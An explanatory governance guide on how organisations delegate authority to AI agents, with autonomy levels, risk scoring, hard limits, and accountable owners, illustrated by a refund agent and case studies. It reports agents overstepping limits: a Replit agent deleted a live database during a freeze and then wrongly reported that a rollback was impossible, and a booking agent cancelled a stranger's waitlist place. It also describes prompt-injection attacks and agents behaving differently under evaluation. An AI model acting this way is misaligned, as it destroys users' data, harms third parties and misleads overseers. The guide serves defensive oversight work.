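# Delegating operational authority to AI agents: accountable owners, pilots and oversight by managers and boards

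## What it means to give an AI agent operational authority

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, with limited human intervention. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, update records, write and deploy code, and make payments. An agent has operational authority when its deployer (the organisation that puts it to work, whether it built the agent or bought it) permits it to change records or systems, move money or make commitments on the organisation's behalf. An agent that signs supplier contracts has a lot of operational authority, while one that only summarises them for a manager has none.

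Two official guides from 2026 address the people who decide how much authority to give AI agents. One is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Singapore's digital minister announced it in Davos on 22 January, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

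The other is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote it: the Directorate's cyber security centre, the national centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency (NSA). NSA (2026) announced it as an information sheet on 30 April 2026 and encouraged organisations to adopt its advice.

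Both documents are guidance, not law. IMDA expects organisations to adopt agents with more confidence once they manage the risks properly, while the six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Some of this caution probably reflects the agencies' concern with critical infrastructure and defence, though they also address industry in general.

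### Agents, chatbots and fixed rules

IMDA concedes that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Managers will find it more useful to know how an agent differs from the two kinds of software it most resembles.

A chatbot produces text for a person to read. If a customer asks how to get a refund, it explains the policy, but someone has to act before any money moves. An agent often uses the same kind of model, but it also has tools, which are connections that let the model search a database, change a record or send a payment. A retailer could turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to the payment system, without changing the model.

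Fixed-rule automation can act without anyone's approval. A typical rule might refund the purchase price if the warehouse scans a returned parcel within 30 days of delivery. A programmer wrote every condition in advance, so anyone who reads the rule knows what the software will do. An agent instead receives a goal and some instructions in ordinary language, and works out the steps itself. It can therefore deal with a message that no programmer anticipated, such as a complaint that the lid doesn't fit and the box has already been thrown out, but it is less predictable. The six agencies warn that an agent may take different actions even when requests look identical, partly because the underlying models have randomness in them and partly because the surrounding information varies.

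IMDA notes that some software agents run entirely on fixed rules, and that most agents inside companies are hybrids, with rules governing some steps and a model choosing others. So when a supplier offers "an agent", the buyer still needs to find out which steps the model chooses. IMDA adds that fixed workflows serve some tasks better.

### One refund, from request to payment

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's AI agent issues 2,000 refunds a day, averaging 40 euros each, for a daily total of about 80,000 euros. The payment system enforces two limits. The action limit blocks any single refund above 100 euros, and the total limit blocks further refunds by the agent once the day's sum reaches 90,000 euros. Employees handle the refunds that these limits block.

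A customer writes that a 38-euro kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The case might run like this:

1. The agent reads the message, together with the retailer's written instructions on refunds.
2. Through a tool connected to the order system, it reads the order: 38 euros, delivered nine days ago, one earlier refund in two years.
3. It decides that the claim needs evidence, and asks the customer for a photograph.
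4. The photograph arrives. The agent decides that the crack is visible, that the claim fits the policy, and that a full refund makes more sense than a replacement.
5. It acts, by instructing the payment system to return 38 euros. The payment system checks both caps and pays.
6. It acts again, marking the order as refunded and emailing the customer to confirm.

The reading in steps 1 and 2 changes no records but exposes customer data to the agent. A chatbot could offer the decisions in steps 3 and 4 as advice. The agent uses operational authority when it makes the payment, changes the order and sends the email. The email counts because IMDA lists sending communications alongside making payments as an irreversible action, and because a promise to a customer is a commitment even if the agent wrote it.

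The caps limit the damage from bad decisions but do not detect them. If a fault led the agent to pay 100 euros on every claim, the total limit would stop it after 900 refunds. But if the agent began approving claims it should refuse, at the usual 40 euros and the usual volume, it would pay out 80,000 euros a day without reaching either cap.

Before the retailer grants the agent any authority, it has to decide whether this is the kind of low-risk task that the six agencies have in mind. Each refund is small, but the agent can spend a total of 90,000 euros a day and read customers' orders. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an attacker breaks into a customer support agent and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

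### What an agent can reach, and how far it goes alone

IMDA splits delegation into two dimensions, action-space and autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. An agent may be limited to a sealed test environment, or it may also reach the company's internal systems or outside services. It may have read-only access or write access as well. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how much a human takes part.

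An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary independently. IMDA illustrates this with three versions of a software engineering agent. The first can search and read any file on its own but can't change anything, so it has a lot of autonomy in a small action-space. The second can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. The third can write, test and deploy code independently, and this combination of high autonomy and a large action-space deserves the most attention. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser, as an employee would, have an unusually large action-space because they don't need a purpose-built connection to each system.

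IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, which it credits to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a paper by Feng and colleagues published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The table applies these degrees to the refund agent, keeping the two caps the same and changing only the autonomy level, which is how far the agent may proceed before a human must approve.

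| IMDA's degree | What the human does | Closest role in the paper | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Operator | An employee approves every action on a claim, including the payment and the email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as payments, and can pause the agent or take over | Collaborator | The agent gathers the evidence; an employee approves each payment and can take over the case |
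| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as payments above a set amount | Approver | The agent pays up to 60 euros unaided and waits for approval between 60 and 100 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing beforehand, but may audit afterwards | Observer | The agent pays anything within the caps; employees review a sample the next day |

The paper has five roles where IMDA has four. The additional role is the consultant, which falls between collaborator and approver. The agent leads the work and asks the human consultant for feedback and preferences. The consultant can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over directly. IMDA includes pausing and requesting changes in its collaborative degree, so that category doesn't distinguish between staff who can take a case away from the agent halfway through and staff who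 can only send it messages. An operations manager would want to know which applies. The paper's observer role is also more limited than IMDA's, since the human's only control is an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer can keep a very capable agent at low autonomy by making it consult someone before each action, or let a weak one run simple calculations unattended. This is a conceptual argument, and the paper sketches a way of measuring autonomy but reports no results from it. The argument implies that a supplier's announcement of a better model is not by itself a reason for the retailer to move its agent down the table.

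The labels can mislead, though. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent needing only a simple approval for a risky action is about as risky as one needing none. If the retailer's staff click "approve" on everything, an agent classified in the third row operates like one in the fourth.

Other scales exist, and some use the same terms differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five roles from the paper by Feng and colleagues and traces such scales back to a ten-level one for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a human invokes it, whereas in the paper by Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human and the agent takes the initiative. The compendium also states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation,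 while Feng and colleagues place two research systems at their highest level. A director who hears "level 3" or "fully autonomous" in a presentation should ask which scale is being used and request a list of what the agent does without approval.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

People often use authority, responsibility and accountability loosely, which causes trouble with agents. Authority is what the agent may do, responsibility is who does which work, and accountability is who answers for the result. In the refund example, the agent has authority to pay up to 100 euros. Engineers are responsible for the connection to the payment system, security staff for testing it, and the customer service team for cases that exceed the caps. One named manager, the accountable owner, answers for the agent's purpose, limits and results and has the power to change or stop it.

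Authority can pass to software because it is a permission. An administrator can give an agent the right to issue refunds, much as she would give it to a new employee, and can take it away. But what its systems allow can differ from what the organisation meant to permit. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its access rights allow it to delete logs even though nobody had decided that it should.

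Work can also pass to software, as when the agent took over examining the photographs from a clerk, but accountability stays with the people and the organisation that deployed the agent. Being accountable for a result means explaining it, correcting it and bearing the consequences of failure. An agent can generate an explanation of a refund, but it cannot compensate a customer with its own money, lose its job or be fined, so any penalty for its mistakes falls on those who deployed it. IMDA likewise holds that deployers and the humans who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Legal liability is a separate question for statutes and courts.

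The manager answers for the human decisions to let an agent judge photographs, where to set the caps, and how soon anyone would notice a run of bad refunds. She does not have to answer for the kettle refund as though she had examined the photograph herself, so holding her accountable is not unfair or hollow just because she never saw the agent's choice and could not have predicted it. IMDA does acknowledge that accountability is harder to fulfil when actions emerge from an agent's interactions and not from fixed logic, and when several companies have supplied parts of the system.

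The more realistic danger is that it becomes unclear who is accountable. The six agencies give the example of several agents that jointly approve payments, each handling a narrow part of the decision. When a payment turns out to be wrong, scattered logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to determine which component or design choice caused the error, and therefore who is responsible.

### How common agents are, and how far governance lags

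AI agents are now common in large companies, though far from universal. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted by the consultancy McKinsey from 4 May to 8 June 2026. The survey defined agents as AI systems that take real-world actions and can handle a workflow by "autonomously planning and executing multiple steps" in it. Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 percent. Across all respondents, no more than 12 percent reported scaling agents in any given function.

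These figures count agents but are weak evidence of how much authority those agents have. The question did not cover what the agents may do without approval, so a company whose agents prepare work for employees to check could give the same answer as one whose agents pay refunds on their own.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), published in January 2026, surveyed 3,235 respondents at director level or above in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It asked: "To what extent is your organization utilizing agentic AI in its operations?" Twenty-three percent answered at least moderately, and 74 percent expected to be doing so within two years. Only 21 percent reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, a figure that should be treated with care.

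Deloitte's conclusion that agents are scaling faster than the guardrails may well be right, but it compares governance in 2025 with a forecast of use in 2027. In 2025, 23 percent of organisations were using agents more than minimally and 21 percent had mature governance, so many of those without mature governance had little to govern yet. The two percentages don't show how many organisations were using agents seriously without governing them, which is the number a board would want. Deloitte also reports, from one of its interviews, that an AI leader discovered the organisation had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running, because teams had built them without central tracking.

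Both surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations. McKinsey and Deloitte also sell advice on adopting and governing AI, so both benefit commercially when readers believe that their competitors are moving quickly and that their own controls are behind.

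## Deciding which tasks to delegate and with what limits

To decide whether to hand refunds to an agent, a manager has to look at the task itself, because the number of other companies using agents doesn't settle the question. She should first ask whether the task needs an agent at all, then score its risks, choose an autonomy level, set limits, and finally accept or refuse the risk that remains. The order matters because a task that a fixed rule can do doesn't need an autonomy level, and she can't judge the remaining risk until she knows the limits.

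### Whether the task needs an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to consider reducing or eliminating a low-value process before giving it to an agent. If a third of the retailer's claims concern lids that crack in transit, better packaging would prevent those claims and remove the risk of an agent mishandling them.

Fixed rules can handle some of the remaining work. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 daily refunds are for parcels returned to the warehouse on time. A rule can pay those, leaving the agent with 800 refunds worth about 32,000 euros a day, most of which require interpreting a message or a photograph. The rule will also make mistakes, such as issuing a refund when the warehouse scans an empty box, but these are easier to trace than the agent's.

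The retailer can also set parts of the agent's procedure in advance. The workflow might always fetch the order and, for a damage claim, request a photograph, leaving the model only to judge what the photograph shows. IMDA considers it more robust to build a sequence of steps into the workflow than to instruct the agent to follow it.

### Scoring the task

IMDA assesses risk by impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable a failure is), and lists factors that affect each. The table applies these factors to the refund agent before the retailer sets any limits.

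| Factor | What raises the risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact: tolerance of error | The work demands accuracy, or important processes depend on it | Each error is small, but payments demand accuracy |
| Impact: sensitive data | The agent reads personal or confidential data, especially if it stores them between sessions | Reads customers' orders |
| Impact: scope of actions | The agent can change data and has many tools | Can pay, change an order and send email |
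| Impact: reversibility | Nobody can easily undo the action | The retailer can't recall a payment or an email |
| Impact and likelihood: external systems | The agent can leak data to outside systems or disrupt them, and attackers can reach it through them | Takes in messages and photographs from strangers |
| Likelihood: autonomy | The agent defines its own workflow | Works out the steps from a written policy |
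| Likelihood: task complexity | The task has many steps or needs subtle analysis | Few steps, but photographs need interpretation |
| Likelihood: outside supplier | The deployer can't see or control how the agent works | Depends on whether the retailer built it or bought it |
| Likelihood: system complexity | Several agents interact | One agent |

IMDA gives no weights or formula for combining the risk factors, which is probably wise. In an average, the simplicity of having only one agent would offset the risk from payments that nobody can reverse, even though having one agent doesn't make those payments reversible.

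The person scoring impact should also consider a whole day's cases, not just one. Twenty clerks tend to make different mistakes, but an agent that misreads the refund policy may repeat the same mistake 2,000 times in a day. A task that looks harmless in a single case can therefore deserve a high impact score.

Any estimate of likelihood has to include deliberate attacks. IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out the specific steps an attacker might take, and taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through every part of the system. In the refund example, the untrusted data arrive with each claim. A language model doesn't reliably distinguish the text it should assess from the instructions it should follow, so a customer could write "a supervisor has already approved this" in the complaint, or in small print on the photograph. This is called prompt injection. Every claimant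 could gain money by it, so the retailer should expect some to try.

### From a score to an autonomy level

In one of IMDA's case studies, a company used scores to set an AI agent's permissions. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent built on Hero, the platform it sells. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the tickets into tiers.

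| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and carries it out once the user confirms; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounting codes, corrections to the way systems exchange data, failed connections | Checks logs, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve before anything happens |
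| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The question about human review is easy to leave out, but asking it keeps a company from writing "a human approves" next to a task that no human could keep up with. Approving all 2,000 of the retailer's refunds at one minute each would take 33 hours of work a day, and a minute isn't long to examine a photograph.

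The results come from Dayos, which sells the product, and the case study cites no outside check. The company says retiring the old system took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year, but it gives no error rate for any tier. The 60 percent in Tier 1 also reflects how often people forget their passwords, so it is a poor measure of how much responsibility the agent has taken on.

Some of the sorting is debatable. An engineer can reverse a password reset, but not whatever an intruder did with the account in the meantime, and intruders have long posed as locked-out employees. The user's confirmation doesn't help if the user is the intruder. Letting the agent judge each ticket's urgency and complexity is also a weakness, because a request for new permissions that it mistakes for a routine access request would get Tier 1 treatment. The safest remedy is to give the agent no technical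 means of carrying out a Tier 3 action, so that if it sorts one wrongly, the attempt fails.

The refund agent would not qualify for Tier 1 under Dayos's criteria, because a payment isn't fully reversible. The retailer could reasonably depart from those criteria here. Reversibility matters because it keeps the final loss small, and a cap on payments can also keep financial losses small, though it can't limit the harm from a leaked address or an insulting email. So the retailer might let the agent make small payments on its own, require approval for larger ones, and bar it from actions such as changing the account that receives a refund.

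MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, classifies whole agents where Dayos classifies tickets. Its scale has five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, which data it sees and how closely humans oversee it. The level determines the route by which a proposed agent gets approved:

- Agents at the lower levels go through a lightweight process.
- Those in the middle go through the company's established AI impact assessment.
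- Higher levels require a review by the team responsible for the company's overall IT architecture, with testing where appropriate.
- For the highest levels, MSD also demands technical measures beyond monitoring. It is building a layer that checks agents' actions against policy while they run, and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that layer is in place.

A company can use both schemes. MSD's helps a company with hundreds of proposals decide where to focus its reviewers' time, while Dayos's helps the people building one agent decide which parts of the job to leave out. Under MSD's scheme, a team in a hurry benefits from describing its agent as less autonomous than it is, so someone outside the team should assign the level.

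### Why limits belong in the connected system

The retailer can write "never refund more than 100 euros" in the agent's instructions, or it can make the payment system reject anything larger. Only the second is really a limit, because the payment system checks the amount regardless of what is said in the conversation. The model processes an instruction as text, along with the customer's message and the rest of the case, and may not follow it. The six agencies warn that agents may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

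An instruction of this kind failed in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from requests in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a freeze on all changes and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

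The agent then produced an apology in which it claimed to have panicked. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model's account of its own behaviour is just more model output. The agent's access clearly allowed it to delete live data throughout the freeze. Masad's main remedy was to change that access. The Stack quotes him as saying that Replit had begun separating development databases from production ones (those holding live data) "to prevent this categorically". Replit's current documentation describes that separation as standard for published apps.

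The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he later got his data back. According to SaaStr's analysis, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Anyone who scores an action as reversible should have an employee reverse it once before the agent goes live, and shouldn't rely on the agent to say whether it can be reversed.

Test environments also have to be truly separate from live data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 case in which a developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test environment contained 614 folders that were pointers to the live files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weaker evidence than the Replit case, which the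 company confirmed.

A coding agent can often do its work without touching live data, but the refund agent has to move real money, so the retailer has to rely on narrow permissions. The payment system could reject every command from the agent except a refund on an existing order, for no more than the customer paid, to the payment method the customer used. IMDA adds a rule of thumb that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who may refund up to 50 euros should not be able to refund 100 by asking the agent to do it.

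#### The gym booking

In August 2026, an Australian man named Andrew asked his AI assistant, which ran on the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, to book a popular gym class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the gym's booking software stopped users from making reservations or joining a waiting list in another person's name, but had no such check on cancellations. The agent cancelled the place of the first person on the waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't, because the software blocked it from putting the stranger back.

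People disagree about how far the agent went beyond Andrew's request. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) places the cancellation after Andrew asked the agent to move him up the list. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had in effect invited it, because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. But The Next Web cites a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC that the first cancellation came before Andrew asked. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said in a notice of 11 August that Andrew had not explicitly approved the action. It linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective by a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. Whichever account is right, one more check in the booking software would have prevented the harm.

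The case gives the retailer's payment team a reason to put a check on every command, including those that take something away from a customer. Deployers whose agents work in other organisations' systems can't add missing checks there, so they can only restrict where the agents go. MSD, for example, by default allows agents built into software it buys to act only within the supplier's own product.

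Instructions are still useful. A columnist at TechRadar now tells every agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible, which may well make trouble less frequent. IMDA also notes that some risks, such as harmful language, are hard to define with fixed rules, so a model has to check for them. It advises adding more monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable.

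### What the refund limits save and what they cost

If 1 percent of the agent's refunds are wrong, the retailer loses about 800 euros a day (20 bad refunds averaging 40 euros each), or 292,000 euros a year, and neither cap reduces this loss. The 1 percent is an assumption, which a trial would have to replace with a measured rate.

The caps limit losses when something goes badly wrong. An agent that paid the 100-euro maximum on all 2,000 requests in a day would pay out 200,000 euros, but the total limit would stop it at 90,000. If the 900 customers who got paid were owed 40 euros each on average, the retailer would have overpaid by 54,000 euros. Employees would also have to process the 1,100 unpaid claims, which would take 110 hours at six minutes each.

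One possible response is to tighten the total limit. The next table compares three settings for that limit on a busy day, when 2,400 requests would normally cost 96,000 euros, and on a runaway day, when the agent pays 100 euros on every request.

| Total limit | Busy day: refunds left to employees | Busy day: staff time | Runaway day: overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82,000 euros | 350 | 35 hours | 49,200 euros |
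| 90,000 euros | 150 | 15 hours | 54,000 euros |
| 100,000 euros | 0 | None | 60,000 euros |

Lowering the limit from 90,000 to 82,000 saves 4,800 euros on a runaway day but adds 20 hours of staff work on every busy day. At 30 euros an hour, that work costs 600 euros, so the tighter limit pays for itself only if there is at least one runaway day for every eight busy days, and an agent that unreliable shouldn't be paying refunds. The tighter limit would also block payments on any day more than 2.5 percent busier than average, and employees who see it block honest refunds every week will soon ask someone to raise it.

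The table also shows that the total limit can achieve little by itself. It must be higher than the normal daily volume, and even a limit of exactly 80,000 euros would allow 48,000 euros in overpayments on a runaway day. The retailer needs other limits to reduce that loss much further.

Forbidding refunds above the price paid would remove most of the overpayment, because the agent could no longer refund 100 euros for a 38-euro kettle. If a fixed rule handled the 1,200 routine returns instead of the agent, the retailer could cut the agent's total limit to 36,000 euros and keep the same proportion of headroom. The overpayment on a runaway day would then fall to 21,600 euros.

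Adding an hourly limit would stop a runaway agent sooner. If requests arrived evenly around the clock, the agent would take almost eleven hours to reach the daily limit of 90,000 euros. An hourly limit of 5,000 euros, one and a half times the normal flow, would stop it after 50 payments, or about 36 minutes, with 3,000 euros overpaid. This works only if the agent stays stopped until someone has checked it. If it restarted each hour, it would still reach the daily limit by the evening. Real customers don't arrive evenly, so the retailer would need a higher hourly limit at peak times.

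People can get around a limit on each action by splitting their claims. A customer who wants 190 euros can ask for 95 twice, so the payment system should also cap the total that any one customer or order can receive.

### Whether agents should do only low-risk tasks

The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would stop many agents from reaching this stage. They have serious reasons. Security tools for agents have gaps, the relevant standards are immature, and controls designed for human staff don't always work on software. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which would make a good test result less reassuring than it is for ordinary software.

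They also worry about how far a single breach can spread. In one hypothetical scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every action.

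Some companies have nevertheless gone further, and IMDA presents several as case studies. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent run its monthly payroll, a sensitive task that is not low-risk. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, which is base salaries plus a margin. Salaries and bank details stay inside a protected area of the hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes. The hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation.

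Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, lets its AI agents read sensitive data, including clients' tax filings, and draft memos on where the clients' wealth came from, but its staff make the final decisions.

The argument for these deployments is that a task's risk depends on what the agent can access and do. Payroll is dangerous work for an agent that can see every salary and transfer any sum, but much less so for one that can do neither. IMDA similarly asks organisations to apply their controls and then judge whether the residual risk is tolerable. But it advises against using unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle financial transactions.

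The agencies could reply that controls fail too, and that Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology and is unusually good at it. Another of IMDA's cases supports their position. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, runs 26 agents around the clock in almost every part of the company, with access to as much information as possible. The agencies say organisations should never grant such broad access. Stability Solutions added further guardrails when it created an agent that talks to outsiders, but internal agents may also read documents and messages that outsiders wrote.

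The agencies' document is less strict than its headline advice to give agents only low-risk work. It recommends requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would have little purpose if agents did only low-risk work. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to "significant opportunities" from agents as well as to the risks. The low-risk rule makes most sense as a default for organisations that can't yet enforce and test the limits they set on agents, which probably means most organisations.

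Neither the agencies nor the companies give failure rates. The agencies rely largely on hypothetical scenarios, and the companies only describe their own designs. The gym case is real, and it complicates the advice, because booking a class is a very low-risk task and the harm came from what the agent had access to. A director who wants to follow the agencies should therefore apply their test to everything the agent could do with its access, not just to the task described in the project proposal.

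The retailer could use Terminal 3's method to bring the refund agent closer to passing that test. It would give the agent only an order reference, the item, the price and the delivery date, and the email system would fill in the name and address. This would reduce the agent's exposure to personal data, but customers will still put personal details in their messages.

### Accepting or refusing the risk that remains

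Once the limits are set, the retailer can compare the remaining losses with the savings. If an employee needs six minutes per refund, the agent saves 200 hours a day, worth 6,000 euros at 30 euros an hour. If 1 percent of payments are wrong, the retailer loses 800 euros a day. At an error rate of 7.5 percent, the losses would cancel out the savings, even before counting the agent's running costs. Employees also make wrong payments, so strictly speaking, only the difference between their error rate and the agent's should count against the agent.

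Whoever signs this decision accepts the risk of a runaway day as well as the average result. Under the original two caps, such a day could cost 54,000 euros in overpayments, or nine days of savings. A retailer with small cash reserves might refuse that risk even though the average looks excellent.

Some of the remaining harm doesn't appear in the payment figures. An agent that wrongly rejects honest claims appears to save the retailer money, and no payment cap will stop it. If it rejects claims more often when customers write in poor English, the retailer is treating perhaps dozens of people unfairly each day. Someone has to check a sample of refusals as well as payments, and a retailer that can't spare anyone to do this has a good reason not to delegate the task.

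IMDA describes its framework as iterative, so after a refusal the manager can go back a step and narrow the task. She might restrict the agent to claims under 30 euros, or let it gather the evidence and leave every payment to an employee. She would then score the narrower task.

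## Appointing an accountable owner

Whoever accepts the refund agent's remaining risk should also be accountable for the agent once it is running. If one manager accepts the risk and another later takes responsibility for the agent, the first has little reason to be careful, and the second manager can fairly object that they would never have accepted that risk.

An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires government agencies to assign responsibilities for agents and "human accountability for decisions resulting from agentic AI systems". But making a human accountable for decisions that an agent took alone over several steps appears only in a list of what compliance may include, so an agency that made a committee accountable could argue that it had complied.

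IMDA is also imprecise on this point. It advises organisations to tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A department stays in place when staff leave, but no particular person in it has to explain a decision such as raising a cap. A supervising agent is a worse choice because it can't be held accountable. The retailer should record a department for continuity and a person for accountability.

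### Four tests of ownership

Naming an accountable owner for an agent is quick and may change nothing. A manager offered the role should try out its powers before she accepts.

**Can the owner set the limits?** She should be able to cut the agent's total limit from 90,000 euros to 50,000 the same afternoon, without persuading the technology department. Raising it should be harder. IMDA's rule of thumb is that nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves. By the same logic, a manager who can commit only 10,000 euros a day on her own signature shouldn't own an agent that pays out 90,000.

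The accountable owner should be able to open the previous day's cases herself, including refusals. If the team that built the agent has to prepare a summary for her, she will learn about its mistakes from the people with the most reason to play them down.

The owner needs enough time and competence to oversee the agent. Reading 40 cases a day at three minutes each takes two hours. A deputy can do most of the reading, but someone's job has to include those hours. The owner needs to know that the agent may follow instructions in a customer's message, and that a small change to the agent's own instructions can alter its decisions, but she doesn't need to write code. IMDA advises every team involved with agents to develop this kind of understanding and keep it current.

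**Can she stop it?** The owner needs a way to switch the agent off and a plan for its work when she does. Stopping it returns 200 hours of work a day to employees, a full day for 25 people. If she has no spare staff and her own results suffer when customers wait, she will be tempted to look for more evidence of a problem while the agent keeps making payments. Her superior has to agree in advance who would do the work, or how long customers may wait.

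If she fails one of these tests, the company should either give her the missing power before appointing her or choose somebody else.

### Choosing between the candidates

The table applies the tests to four people who might own the refund agent in a typical large retailer.

| Candidate | Limits | Record | Time and competence | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service, whose budget pays for refunds | Sets them within her budget | Needs direct access | Knows refunds, must learn about agents | Can decide, if she has staff to fall back on |
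| Head of technology | Can change any setting, but doesn't decide refund policy | Has full access | Knows software, doesn't know refunds | Can switch it off, but someone else gets the backlog |
| Head of the central AI office | Sets company-wide rules, not refund policy | Usually has access | Knows agents, but has many to look after | Only if the company gives the office that power |
| Employee who launched the agent | Has no authority to set them | Has access while the project lasts | Knows this agent best, but has another job | May know how, but lacks the authority |

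The head of customer service is the best choice because she already answers for refund costs and for how the company treats its customers. The others would have to ask her whether a particular refusal was right.

By the same reasoning, the right owner depends on what the agent does. The head of technology should own an agent that deploys code or handles IT tickets, because he is accountable for keeping systems reliable. An employee can own an agent that drafts her emails.

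A central AI office is better used to set common standards and advise the owners of agents than to own agents itself. It can also tell the board which agents have no owner. Boards like a central office because it gives them one person to call, but if each agent needs two hours of its owner's attention a week, owning 20 agents would fill the office head's 40-hour week.

Owners' goals will sometimes conflict. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. If different managers own the two agents, each agent may be doing what its manager wants. The managers' common superior has to decide the company's priorities, because changing either agent's settings won't resolve the disagreement.

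A drawback of choosing the head of customer service is that she benefits when refund costs fall, even if the agent is turning away honest customers. Someone outside her department therefore needs to check how she uses her authority.

### Dividing the duties

An accountable owner shares the work with others. IMDA illustrates how a company might divide it among key decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. The key decision makers range from board members to department leaders, a group too broad to show who decides what. The illustration also doesn't list an owner or internal audit (the staff who check a company's controls and report to its board) separately.

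The next table adds those roles. The duties of builders, security staff and users largely follow IMDA's, and the other duties are one reasonable way to fill the gaps.

| Who | Duty | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Decides how much risk the company will accept from agents | Agrees that an agent may pay customers, and up to what daily loss |
| Senior executive | Appoints owners, settles conflicts between them and provides the means to stop an agent | The chief operating officer appoints the head of customer service and agrees on fallback staff |
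| Owner | Answers for purpose, limits and results | Signs the refund policy and both caps, and reads a sample of cases |
| Builders | Design, test, monitor and release the agent in phases, and teach users about it | Connect it to the payment system, and change no goal or limit without the owner's approval |
| Security | Sets baseline protections and stages attacks | Submits fake claims containing hidden instructions |
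| Users | Attend training, follow the policy and report faults promptly | Clerks handle blocked refunds and report odd decisions |
| Internal audit | Checks whether everyone else did what they claim | Traces 100 refunds back to the authority behind them, and has someone attempt a payment of 101 euros |

The company can't use a table like this to reassign duties that the law places on its directors, or to repair a weak contract with a supplier.

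PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, divides duties in a similar way but on a smaller scale. The firm's AI Factory built a system in which three agents retrieve source material and draft sections of internal reports. The use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need and remains accountable for its responsible use, including suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The AI Factory designs, maintains and monitors the system. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

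PwC also assigned responsibility for handling changes to the underlying model, which companies can easily forget to do. The AI Factory watches for these changes and manages updates, so users don't have to work out why the drafts have changed. The retailer should make its builders responsible for handling model changes and require them to tell the owner about them.

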